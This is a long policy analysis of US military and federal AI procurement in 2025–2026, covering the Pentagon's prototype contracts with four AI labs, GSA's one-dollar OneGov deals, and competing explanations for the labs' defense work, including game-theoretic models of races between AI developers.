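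The Pentagon could fairly reply that prototype agreements are meant for testing. It had committed $2 million to find out whether Grok was useful, and it could reject whatever xAI built. A chatbot's behavior on social media is also a poor guide to how well it would sort maintenance records for the Air Force.

That defense applies to the model but not to the company. The July posts were evidence about xAI's release process, in which it changed Grok, released the new version to the public and learned from the public what the change had done. A military customer needs to know whether its supplier would notice such a change, especially if the model is an agent that acts on its own. The government can protect itself by testing each new version, as it does with Claude Gov, but the supplier should do that testing first.

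Another reason to vet a supplier before signing is that, under the agreements, a lab could receive briefings on military missions and threats before it finished its prototype. The CDAO could assess the model's reliability later, but it had to decide at the start whether to trust the company with secrets. Senator Warren's office (2025) complained that nothing indicated that the contract limited how Musk could use such data or information about his competitors. He had already had access to sensitive contracting and personnel data while working for the government.

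How xAI got onto the list is disputed. A former Pentagon employee who worked on the early stages of the project told NBC News that as late as March 2025 there was no plan to include Grok. Elizabeth Warren quoted a former contracting official, possibly the same person, who said the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" after the other companies had been under consideration for months.

Musk had spent months in the White House running the campaign to cut federal spending, and he still had friends in the administration in July, so it is reasonable to suspect favoritism. A personal favor from Trump is unlikely, though, because the two had fallen out publicly in June and Trump had threatened to cancel all of Musk's government contracts. xAI's late entry could also be innocent. The company was only two years old, and officials who drew up a list of leading labs under Biden could reasonably have left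 it off and then added it as Grok improved.

The notices show that the CDAO did not base its award amounts on suppliers' track records. It gave xAI the same ceiling and the same $1,999,998 as Anthropic, whose models agencies were already using in their most secret work.

In September 2025, Senator Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what xAI would do under the contract, how its terms differed from the other labs' and who would answer for any failures. The questions appear in her office's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*. Her letter called the xAI contract "uniquely troubling", and her press secretary told DefenseScoop that Warren had not written about the other three contracts. In 2026 her office sent Hegseth another letter, about Grok in classified systems, which again cited the report that xAI was a late addition.

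Warren had good reason to start with xAI, but the CDAO also did not say how it had checked Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models. Unlike with xAI, the Pentagon or other agencies had already been using some of those models for a while, so officials had some experience with them.

### Why the Pentagon hired four suppliers

The Pentagon could already get ordinary commercial models without these contracts, which mainly added access to the labs' people. The CDAO said in its announcement that military commands could already use several models through a service run by the Army, and others inside data systems such as Maven, the successor to the project that Google had left. An official told DefenseScoop in June that access to "top tier talent" from companies like OpenAI was critical, and the CDAO wrote in July that it was bringing in the best American frontier talent to work on military problems.

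Like Palantir and the other contractors, the Pentagon had good reason not to depend on one lab. It could also give two models the same task and compare the results. According to Dawn, the awards addressed concerns about competition. Meta was the only major American lab without a contract, perhaps because anyone could already download Llama.

The CDAO also had its own reasons. Important posts in the office had been empty since the change of administration, and Breaking Defense reported rumors that the Pentagon might cut it or merge it with something else. Managing the department's best-known AI contracts would help it survive. Speed was clearly a goal too. The office proudly wrote that the awards showed that defense purchasing "can move at the speed of emerging technology". Even so, the Pentagon had studied generative AI for almost 18 months before approving further investment.

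Having four suppliers strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position with each lab. If only one lab had been willing to work with the military, officials would have had to accept its limits or go without. With four under contract, a lab that insisted on a strict limit knew that the Pentagon could take the work to a competitor. The Pentagon also negotiated each agreement separately, so it could press the labs one at a time.

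Some labs were more exposed to this than others. OpenAI received its contract a month before the others, but the deal was not exclusive, and CDAO officials were promising awards to its competitors the day after announcing it. Google had other large businesses to rely on. xAI had the least experience with government and the most to gain from a Pentagon contract, so it was in a weak position to make demands.

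Anthropic had the best position in classified work, where Claude still had no frontier competitor in March 2026, according to SpaceWar. Because replacing Claude would take time, Anthropic kept some leverage after the July contracts. But the contracts made a replacement easier to find, since three other labs now had agreements that the Pentagon could expand. When its talks with Anthropic were failing in early 2026, the Pentagon began to work out an alternative with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

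The labs had leverage too. Even the full $200 million was small next to what the larger ones earned or raised elsewhere, so they could afford to refuse bad terms. All four could also have agreed to insist on a few shared limits, which would have left the Pentagon with no alternative supplier, but there is no sign that they tried in 2025.

Competition between labs could weaken caution even if nobody at a lab wants it to. A company that keeps a limit may lose the contract, and if a competitor then does the work without the limit, keeping it has protected nobody. Managers who reason this way can drop a rule they believe in. In July 2025 this pressure was still mostly potential. None of the four labs is known to have dropped a test or a restriction to win its contract, and because so little money had been committed, none yet had much to lose by refusing.

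## August 2025 onward: one-dollar deals and how little the government paid

In August 2025, a month after the Pentagon awards, the frontier labs began selling their chatbots across the federal government for a dollar or less. Most of this was office software for civilian agencies, not defense work. But the labs must have wanted something other than the money from these sales, and that motive may also explain why they pursued the Pentagon.

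### How the deals worked

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, launched its OneGov strategy in April 2025. Until then, agencies had negotiated separate contracts for the same software, and some paid much more than others. GSA's *OneGov IT* explains that the agency now agrees on one price and one set of terms with a product's maker. Other agencies then order on those terms, usually through a reseller.

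GSA (2025) announced its $1 deal with OpenAI on August 6 and encouraged other American AI companies to "follow OpenAI's lead". Six days later, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic had matched that price and was covering Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Anthropic said in *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government* that it hoped others would take "similar steps". GSA then announced lower prices from Google in August (GSA, 2025) and from xAI in September (GSA, 2025).

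| Company | Announced | Price | Original term | Who was covered | What was included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 6, 2025 | $1 per agency | One year | Executive branch agencies | ChatGPT Enterprise, 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, training |
| Anthropic | August 12, 2025 | $1 | One year | All three branches | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government |
| Google | August 21, 2025 | $0.47 per agency | One year | Federal agencies | Gemini models, search, image and video generation, NotebookLM, ready-made and custom agents |
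| xAI | September 25, 2025 | $0.42 per agency | 18 months | Federal agencies | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, engineers to help set them up, training |

Sources disagree about whether the price was $1 per agency or $1 per user. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) and GSA's announcement both say $1 per agency, but GSA's OneGov website later listed OpenAI's price as $1 per user. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) also gives Anthropic's price as $1 per user. A large department would pay one dollar under the first reading and tens of thousands under the second, both far less than an ordinary software bill.

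The 58-cent difference between the offers could not have mattered to any agency's budget, but it did make headlines. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) pointed out that xAI had undercut OpenAI, Musk's "arch-rival". The longer term and free engineers in xAI's offer were probably worth far more to an agency than the savings.

### What the discount was worth

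Before the deal, the government had contracted to pay $191 per user per year for ChatGPT, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1.91 million a year. Under the announced terms, it would have paid $1. If the price was instead $1 per user, it would have paid $10,000, still a discount of more than 99%.

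By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under OneGov, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). If each order had cost a dollar, the government would have spent about $120 to make AI tools available to some 3.4 million people.

GSA credits its AI agreements with saving the government about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees it says the agreements reached. That is about twice the old yearly price of ChatGPT. Employees may have had access to several products, which would raise the total. But the government saved that much only if agencies would otherwise have bought all this software at the higher prices, and few would have paid for several chatbots for every employee. The number of employees with access is also a poor measure of how many used the software.

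### Pentagon money as a share of revenue

The labs' Pentagon contracts had much larger headline values than the one-dollar deals. Spread over two years, each contract's $200 million ceiling is $100 million a year, and the roughly $2 million obligated at signing is about $1 million a year. By comparison, OpenAI's 2025 revenue was an estimated $13 billion and Anthropic's about $4.5 billion.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
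|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025, estimated | $13 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Share if the Pentagon paid the full ceiling | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Share from the money obligated at signing | 0.008% | 0.02% |

The Pentagon had committed less than a dollar for every $10,000 that OpenAI earned from everyone else, and a little over two dollars for every $10,000 that Anthropic did. Even if the revenue estimates were off by half, the money obligated would be trivial for both companies. Payments up to the ceiling would be noticeable for Anthropic but would not make it dependent on the Pentagon.

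These figures leave out the labs' costs. A lab that assigned a dozen engineers with security clearances to its Pentagon prototype could easily have spent more than $1 million a year on their pay. Both the Pentagon contracts and the OneGov deals may have lost money at first.

### What a seller gains

The most obvious advantage for the labs is that agencies get used to their products. Suppose a benefits office gets Claude for a dollar. Over the year, its staff write instructions that make the model draft letters in the approved style, store reference documents in shared projects, and train new colleagues on it. Gemini might do the job just as well, but the office would have to rebuild all of this to find out. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, calls this behavioral lock-in. She told a webinar that people mostly stay with what they have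 because "it's just such a pain to migrate".

A first sale also makes later security approvals easier. An agency may not use a cloud service until its own security staff authorize it, which takes time and paperwork. *Buy SI*, GSA's guide to buying AI, recommends reusing an authorization that another agency has granted. Once one department has authorized Grok, the next can adopt it with less work, which gives xAI another selling point.

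The deals may also have improved the companies' standing in Washington. PYMNTS suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might gain "practical feedback and political goodwill" while officials debated how to regulate them. GSA's announcements gave the companies a chance to praise the administration. Musk, despite his falling-out with Trump, thanked "President Trump and his administration" in September for opening every agency to xAI.

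These token-price deals can lead to contracts at regular prices. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* interprets the low prices as a bid for long-term federal contracts. Some sellers prepared for this from the start. xAI's 42-cent deal included an "upgrade path" to subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits and security suited to the Pentagon. Google's reseller, Carahsoft, told agencies that they would have to renew Gemini at a per-user price when the promotion ended.

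### The objections and GSA's answer

Within ten days of the first deal, Ask Sage, a competitor that gives agencies access to AI models through its own platform, filed protests with the Government Accountability Office against the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025) dates the protests to August 15. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force chief software officer who runs Ask Sage, argued that the agreements broke pricing rules, avoided competition, failed to meet security requirements and would lock agencies in. He also complained in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that the agreements covered a single year and did not make clear what would happen afterwards.

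Chaillan had an interest in the matter, since his customers could now get ChatGPT almost free from its maker, but he could still be right. A small firm cannot match a one-dollar price, however good its product, while a lab with billions in revenue or investment can absorb the loss for a year. If small firms give up on the federal market, agencies will have fewer suppliers to choose from when prices rise. GSA went ahead anyway, signing Google six days after the protest and xAI the following month.

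Tillipman was concerned about the government's bargaining position. Federal purchasing rules include a warning about "buying-in", in which a company bids below cost and expects to recover the loss through later orders or inflated follow-on contracts. She argued in a March 2026 paper that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal", and that agencies should secure terms and prepare to walk away while the product was still cheap. For example, an agency could have insisted on a second-year price before letting 10,000 people build their work around a chatbot.

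Cheap products also tend to get less scrutiny. An official who wants to spend $1.9 million has to justify it, and competitors will ask for a chance to bid, but nobody has much reason to question a one-dollar order. GSA says agencies must still follow the usual ordering rules under OneGov, including those on competition. But those rules let agencies place very small orders without seeking competing quotes, so the safeguard is weakest for these deals.

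The security objection has some support, because the government put Claude Enterprise on sale well before finishing the main security check on it. That check is FedRAMP, the program through which the government reviews the security of cloud services. GSA requires providers to be authorized "or in the process of obtaining authorization". Claude for Government had FedRAMP's highest grade when Anthropic put it in the $1 offer. Claude Enterprise, which was in the same offer, was still "in process" for the middle grade 14 months later, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). GSA's rule allowed this, and each agency's security staff still had to approve the product.

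Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, told FedScoop that OneGov might make buying more efficient but leave GSA's contracting staff between an agency and its supplier. An agency unhappy with a chatbot's performance wants to confront the company directly, or, as he put it, "to have the hammer".

GSA denies that OneGov limits competition or locks agencies in. It points out that no agency has to buy any of the products and that the makers still compete for each agency's orders. Laura Stanton, who was acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". She also argued that the government loses bargaining power when each agency buys alone. GSA had also set up USAi, a free service where staff could experiment with AI in a secure environment.

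At least four labs offered nearly free products, which gave agencies more choice than they usually have and made it less likely that one supplier would dominate the whole government. The offers did less to reduce the risk of lock-in, because an office could choose freely among four chatbots in August and still be stuck with its choice by the following summer. Agencies could compare models better on USAi than by relying on one of them every day for a year, but GSA later began charging agencies for USAi.

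### When the first year ended

In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that he did not expect renewals at $1. He thought the companies would base each agency's price on its usage and show their calculations. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers were due to end on September 30, 2026, and that August agencies still had no public renewal plan.

OpenAI was the first to settle, agreeing on September 10 to sell its models at half price from October 2026 until the end of 2028. Agencies would pay by the token, a small unit of the text the models process. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that the company also waived a license fee of $15 per user per month. For the agency with 10,000 users, that fee would have been $1.8 million a year. OpenAI extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments,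 which brought the number of eligible people to about 23 million.

Anthropic's Claude offer is missing from a version of GSA's OneGov price list that apparently dates from the first half of 2026. The most likely reason is the administration's order that agencies stop using Claude, which arose from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The offer had returned by September, when Anthropic extended it for a month. On October 27 the company replaced it with a 40% discount on tokens, available until January 2029 and also open to state and local governments.

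Google extended its original 47-cent offer in September and again in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*), so agencies can use Gemini on those terms until February 28, 2027. xAI's first deal runs until March 2027.

Paying by the token makes budgets harder to plan. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, quotes Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warning that a few "power users" can account for much of the cost. Suppose that 9,500 of the agency's 10,000 staff each use $10 worth of tokens a month for letters and summaries, while the other 500, who are programmers, run agents that use $1,000 worth each. At half price, the first group would cost $570,000 a year and the programmers $3 million. The agency, which paid one dollar the year before, would owe $3.57 million, 84% of it for 5% of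 its staff.

Tillipman's prediction about lost leverage has held up only partly. Agencies now pay more than a token price for ChatGPT and Claude, and leaving would be harder than it was in 2025. But GSA obtained large discounts that last more than two years and require no minimum purchase, and Google's 47-cent offer gives agencies a cheap alternative, at least until it expires. Competition between the labs seems to have protected the government from the worst of the lock-in. A percentage discount offers less protection than a fixed price, though, because the labs set the list prices.

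### Revenue as a motive

In the first year, the Pentagon contracts brought in little and the OneGov deals brought in practically nothing, so the labs can't have made these deals for the money agencies were paying them at the time.

Future revenue is a much better explanation. Anthropic says its October 2026 agreement will save the government an estimated $1 billion. If that saving is the agreement's 40% discount off list prices, governments would use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at those prices and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion over about 27 months. The $1.5 billion would be seven and a half times the ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. The estimate may be too optimistic, and it covers every level of government, but demand was rising fast. Anthropic reported that about 500 government organizations used Claude and that use by federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year.

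Nobody at Anthropic could have known this in August 2025, but a rough calculation would have been enough to interest any of the labs. A company that signed up all 3.5 million of those federal employees at the old ChatGPT price of $191 would have earned about $670 million a year, or about 5% of OpenAI's estimated 2025 revenue and 15% of Anthropic's. Losing money for a year to compete for that business is an ordinary commercial gamble, and a lab could take it without believing that America is racing China.

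The labs may have believed that as well. When the $1 deal was announced, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "America's AI leadership" required government institutions to have the best tools. GSA's purchasing chief, Josh Gruenbaum, tied the xAI deal to Trump's promise to "win the global AI race". But a lab that cared only about sales would have priced its product the same way, so the nominal prices aren't evidence of which motive mattered more.

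The one-dollar deals are better evidence of a race between labs. If offices tend to keep the first chatbot they learn to use, a lab that arrives a year late may find its customers already taken, even if its model is better. OpenAI's competitors therefore had good reason to follow it within weeks and to accept a loss. Labs have the same motive to hurry at the Pentagon, where a prototype can lead to a production contract. However, the clearest sign of haste in the OneGov deals is that Anthropic sold Claude Enterprise before FedRAMP had authorized it, which GSA's rules permitted.

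## The reasons given by the end of 2025, and the other explanations

By the end of 2025 there were at least five explanations for the labs' turn to defense work. The labs mostly talked about the race between states. Outsiders were more inclined to point to the race between labs, future revenue or political protection. A more hopeful explanation was that a careful lab works with the military to make it more careful. Several of these motives could lead to the same decision. A company might sell to the government for a dollar this year because it wants paying customers next year, because it thinks America must stay ahead of China, or because it wants political allies in Washington.

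An executive could believe all of these reasons at once, so it is more useful to ask what a lab would do differently if one of them were its main reason than to ask which one is sincere.

### Democracies must lead

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put this case in "Who will control the future of AI?", published in The Washington Post on July 25, 2024. As Ma (2024) recounts in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, Altman described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies, which would spread the benefits, and AI that authoritarian governments would use to expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He noted that China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they could force companies to share user data and could build new cyberweapons.

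Altman wanted an American-led coalition to protect its lead with better security, build far more data centers and power plants, set rules for exports and foreign investment, and establish international norms for AI. None of these steps requires an army to use ChatGPT, so a reader could accept his article's whole argument for an American lead and still want OpenAI to stay out of military work.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave military power a larger role. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace", published in October 2024, is mostly about what powerful AI could do for medicine, poverty and peace. But he also described an "entente" of democracies, an idea he credited to a draft from RAND, a think tank that advises the Pentagon. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarizes the plan, which works roughly like this:

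1. The allied democracies scale up their AI quickly.
2. They restrict their rivals' access to advanced chips, so that the rivals can't keep pace.
3. They use the lead to build armed forces that are superior because of AI. This is the stick.
4. They offer authoritarian countries access to AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. This is the carrot.
5. Each authoritarian government must then take the offer or face the stronger military.

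Someone who believes in the third step has a reason to sell to the Pentagon regardless of the contract's size. The second step also explains Anthropic's campaign for chip controls. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic in December 2025, called access to advanced chips the one point he wanted senators to remember. He said the Biden administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough to extend America's lead, although according to Transformer he had helped shape that administration's chip controls.

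The entente only works if the lead is large and lasts long enough to bargain with. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A coalition can't threaten anyone with a two percent lead. Amodei would answer that the chip controls are there to widen the gap, and that small differences between today's models are weak evidence of who can afford to train the next ones.

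In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one's politics. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people at most mental work. Anyone who fears losing control of such a system will worry most about the strategy's first step, because allies who scale up quickly may have little time to make their own AI safe, and the winner of the race would then be the first to risk losing control.

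If the race between states was the main motive, a lab should have welcomed Pentagon contracts for other American labs, favored selling to allied governments, and moved fastest after news from China.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned China when explaining why it had loosened its rules in 2024, which seems to count against this explanation. But Amodei was already using the argument in July 2023, when, Abiri notes, he told Congress that pausing AI development would only hand America's power to adversaries who did not share its values. He could have had this in mind when Anthropic wrote its first exceptions a year later, even though the announcement didn't mention it.

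### Human-level AI, or software that is useful now

Amodei's plan assumes that AI will soon be extremely powerful. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that by 2027 the frontier labs' AI would probably outperform Nobel laureates in most scientific and technical fields (Amodei and Pottinger 2025). They expected it to finish tasks that take people months or years, "such as designing new weapons or curing diseases". If they were right, a lead of even a year could decide which countries were safe from which others, and a government that had not learned to use AI by then would waste that lead.

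The labs hardly needed this forecast to sell their products. Anthropic and Palantir advertised faster work with large numbers of documents, OpenAI offered to help with health care and purchasing data, and Anduril wanted a clearer picture of incoming drones. In an interview from the time of the 2026 dispute, transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said Anthropic worked with the military because the country had to be defended against autocratic adversaries. He named uses that already existed, such as cyber and "combat support operations".

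The general case for American leadership, at least as Amodei made it, depended heavily on human-level AI being near, while the case for a particular product depended on what it could do that year. The government could buy AI without believing the forecast. Transformer reports that several of Trump's officials rejected the idea that AGI was near, and that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called it "a distraction". The administration still pushed agencies to buy AI. David Sacks, then its AI czar, thought winning meant that the world would run on American technology.

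A tool that summarizes maintenance records will be about as useful in six months as it is now, so its usefulness is a poor reason to skip a test. The forecast is a stronger reason to hurry, but it's also a reason for more care, because the predicted system would be more dangerous if it misbehaved. Immediate usefulness can justify haste in drone defense, where a soldier whose base is under attack can reasonably prefer an imperfect tool today to a better one next year.

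### No lab could leave the customer to a rival

Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). If the companies' race came first, the labs' reasoning would be roughly that the Pentagon will buy AI from somebody, so a lab that refuses only gives the money, experience and relationships with officials to a competitor that may be less careful.

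People at the labs make a similar argument against slowing down research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a standard objection inside the industry that a lab may lose its commercial lead if it slows down.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out the logic in *Racing to the Precipice*, long before there were frontier labs in today's sense. In their model, several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone.

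A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, it values a rival's success half as much as its own. When the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader takes every precaution, its safety is 1. The follower can then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.9, which gives it almost a 90% chance of success, worth about 0.9. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.5, so the follower cuts its safety, and the leader has to do the same to stay ahead.

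They stop cutting safety when the leader's safety reaches 0.2. To win, the follower would have to go below 0.1, which would make a win worth less than 0.1. Letting the leader win gives the follower a 20% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is worth 0.1, so it gains nothing by cutting further. The leader wins with an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader had been ahead by 0.4 instead, they would have stopped when its safety was 0.8, with a 20% chance of disaster.

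In the model, close races are the most dangerous. Having more teams increases the danger when every team can see the others' capabilities, and so does enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams would be safest if none of them knew any team's capabilities, including their own. But a later study, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are likely to decide the race. Otherwise public knowledge can help, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

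Defense contracting differs from the theoretical model in several ways, so the model doesn't apply directly to four labs of similar ability competing for Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon gave all four contracts with the same ceiling, so there was no single prize for arriving first. It can also act on its own preferences by testing and rejecting an AI system, paying more for a reliable one, or pressing a lab to drop a restriction. The theoretical model has no such customer, and its teams win on speed alone.

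The model also represents safety as a single quantity that slows development. That describes skipped tests well enough, but dropping a rule against weapons work doesn't make a lab's next AI system arrive sooner; it only allows the lab to make a sale. Most of the restrictions at issue in these deals were of this kind, so a lab could have finished every test and still given up something important under pressure from a competitor.

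The model omits two other things that affect how strong that pressure is. It assumes a disaster hurts every team equally, but a military AI system that mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher kills the people on the bus and may do the lab very little harm. That could make labs less careful than the model predicts. On the other hand, the teams in the model race only once, while real contracts come up for renewal and engineers talk, so a lab with a bad record may suffer for it later.

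Gan applied a more elaborate model to today's labs. In his main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on how much computing power they may use for research would stretch this to 69 months. One lab slowing down alone would cause a much shorter delay, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. This supports the lab manager who says that abstaining is futile, but it is at least as strong an argument for a rule that binds every lab.

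Gan assumed how hard the labs race rather than measuring it. He set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, and he took the 18 months and the risk of catastrophe from another group's scenario. The labs in his model also earn nothing from serving customers, so a Pentagon contract would not affect them.

A little evidence comes from real people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants didn't know how many rounds there would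 be.

The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% versions. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just done so. Those who had fallen behind also chose it more often, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anybody relies on these results. Players with a small amount of money at stake may also behave differently from a company that has lawyers and a safety team.

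If labs were mainly racing one another, each should move soon after a competitor does, and when one drops a restriction, others should follow. A lab that is behind should be especially quick to drop its own.

### Future revenue

The labs also had ordinary business reasons to court the Pentagon. The early payments were very small compared with their other revenue, but the labs could see that spending was rising. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The tech workers of No Tech for Apartheid said Google changed its policy because it wanted government contracts, and business journalists explained the one-dollar deals similarly.

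On this account, the labs talk about China to sell their products. They would enter the market when agencies were ready to buy, charge little until the agencies depended on the product, and then raise prices. They would judge restrictions by their effect on profit.

A lab motivated only by revenue might still keep some restrictions. A bank or a European ministry may prefer a supplier that has refused to help with mass surveillance, and the engineers a lab wants to hire may prefer to work for one. If keeping a limit cost a lab $200 million in Pentagon work but brought in $300 million elsewhere, the lab would keep it for the money alone. It is therefore hard to refute the revenue explanation by pointing to a single act of principle without knowing roughly what the lab expected to gain from it.

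### Political protection

The government can help an AI company in ways worth far more than a contract. It can override state laws, speed up approval of power plants and decide who may buy advanced chips. A company that supplies the armed forces can ask for this help as a partner in national security, and officials may hesitate to weaken a supplier they rely on.

Altman's 2024 article can be read as a request of this kind. Lockwood's *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* quotes Altman's statement that public-private partnerships would "equip U.S. firms with the computing power" to expand access to AI. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes an undertone in the article that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. On the day the article appeared, the head of the Center for AI Policy, which campaigns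 for AI safety laws, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but complained that the article fell short (*CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, 2024).

The clearest evidence is in the labs' March 2025 replies to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Abiri compared the replies. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked for a cross-agency effort to remove barriers to "rapid AI deployment", and warned that American developers might have to move overseas if they could not get enough energy. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's reply, in which the company used the rivalry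 to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

These documents show that the labs cited national security when they asked for favors, but not that they took on defense work to get them. OpenAI would have wanted cheap power and fewer state laws even without defense work, and companies writing to an administration that talks about dominance will naturally use its vocabulary.

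The companies also disagreed about chip controls. Anthropic pressed for tighter ones, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, called them misguided. A company that only wanted to please the White House would have had to guess which side would win.

If protection was the main motive, we would expect a lab to make generous offers when a new administration arrives or a bill is pending. We would also expect it to quickly drop a restriction that powerful officials dislike, even if little money is at stake.

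### Influence for caution

The most favorable explanation assumes that the military will use AI regardless of whether a particular lab supplies it. By supplying it, a lab can put limits in the contract, show officials where the model fails and get warnings about dangers it could not study alone. Otherwise, it can only argue its case in public. Anthropic fits this explanation best. It reserved the right to judge an agency's safeguards and oversight before granting an exception, and it worked with nuclear specialists to find out what its models might reveal.

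Some of the lobbying fits as well. Abiri notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also emphasized working with government on security in the same replies that asked for faster deployment and lighter regulation. This included a capacity for federal agencies to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system". The labs would not have asked the government to get better at finding faults in their systems if they had only wanted to be left alone.

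But managers can very easily talk themselves into this. At each step they can say that giving up one more limit will preserve the lab's influence over the next decision, and after five steps the lab still has influence but has given up all its limits. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, the interviewer put a ruder version of this criticism to Amodei, saying that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission "all marketing".

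Someone who sincerely holds this view should be able to say in advance what the lab would refuse to do. This kind of influence also depends on the customer needing the lab, since officials can ignore a supplier they can easily replace. So if this explanation is right, a lab would keep its most important limits even if it lost the contract, and would try to persuade competitors to adopt them too.

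### Is the arms race the companies' own story?

*Artificial Power*, a 2025 AI Now Institute report by Brennan, Kak and Myers West, makes the critics' case at length. Its chapter *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that since the mid-2010s people with an interest in the industry have used the race with China to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. More recently, it says, the race has also brought the companies investment and subsidies. The report counts the labs' new military work as part of the same pattern, because that work lets companies present themselves as national assets and their critics as a threat to the national interest.

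One anecdote suggests that the story about China came before the evidence. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman warned people in American intelligence about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. An official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer also points out that China's main national AI plan does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading ordinary AI through the economy.

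Researchers have increasingly studied the language of an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Abiri, a law professor in China who is less interested in whether the race is real, argues that the word "race" turns ordinary choices about regulation into questions of national survival, so that leniency looks like the only patriotic option. One example he gives is Google's shift from its 2018 pledge to the claim that democracies should lead.

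The critics have shown that companies benefit from the story, which is a good reason to check it carefully but doesn't make it false. Abiri's own research includes some of the best evidence that Beijing thinks competitively too. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips. A prominent Chinese computer scientist wrote in the party's newspaper that AI was the commanding height for competition among major powers. In 2023 Beijing also dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, although it kept strict rules on content.

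Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are both investing so much in AI because it can greatly increase a state's power.

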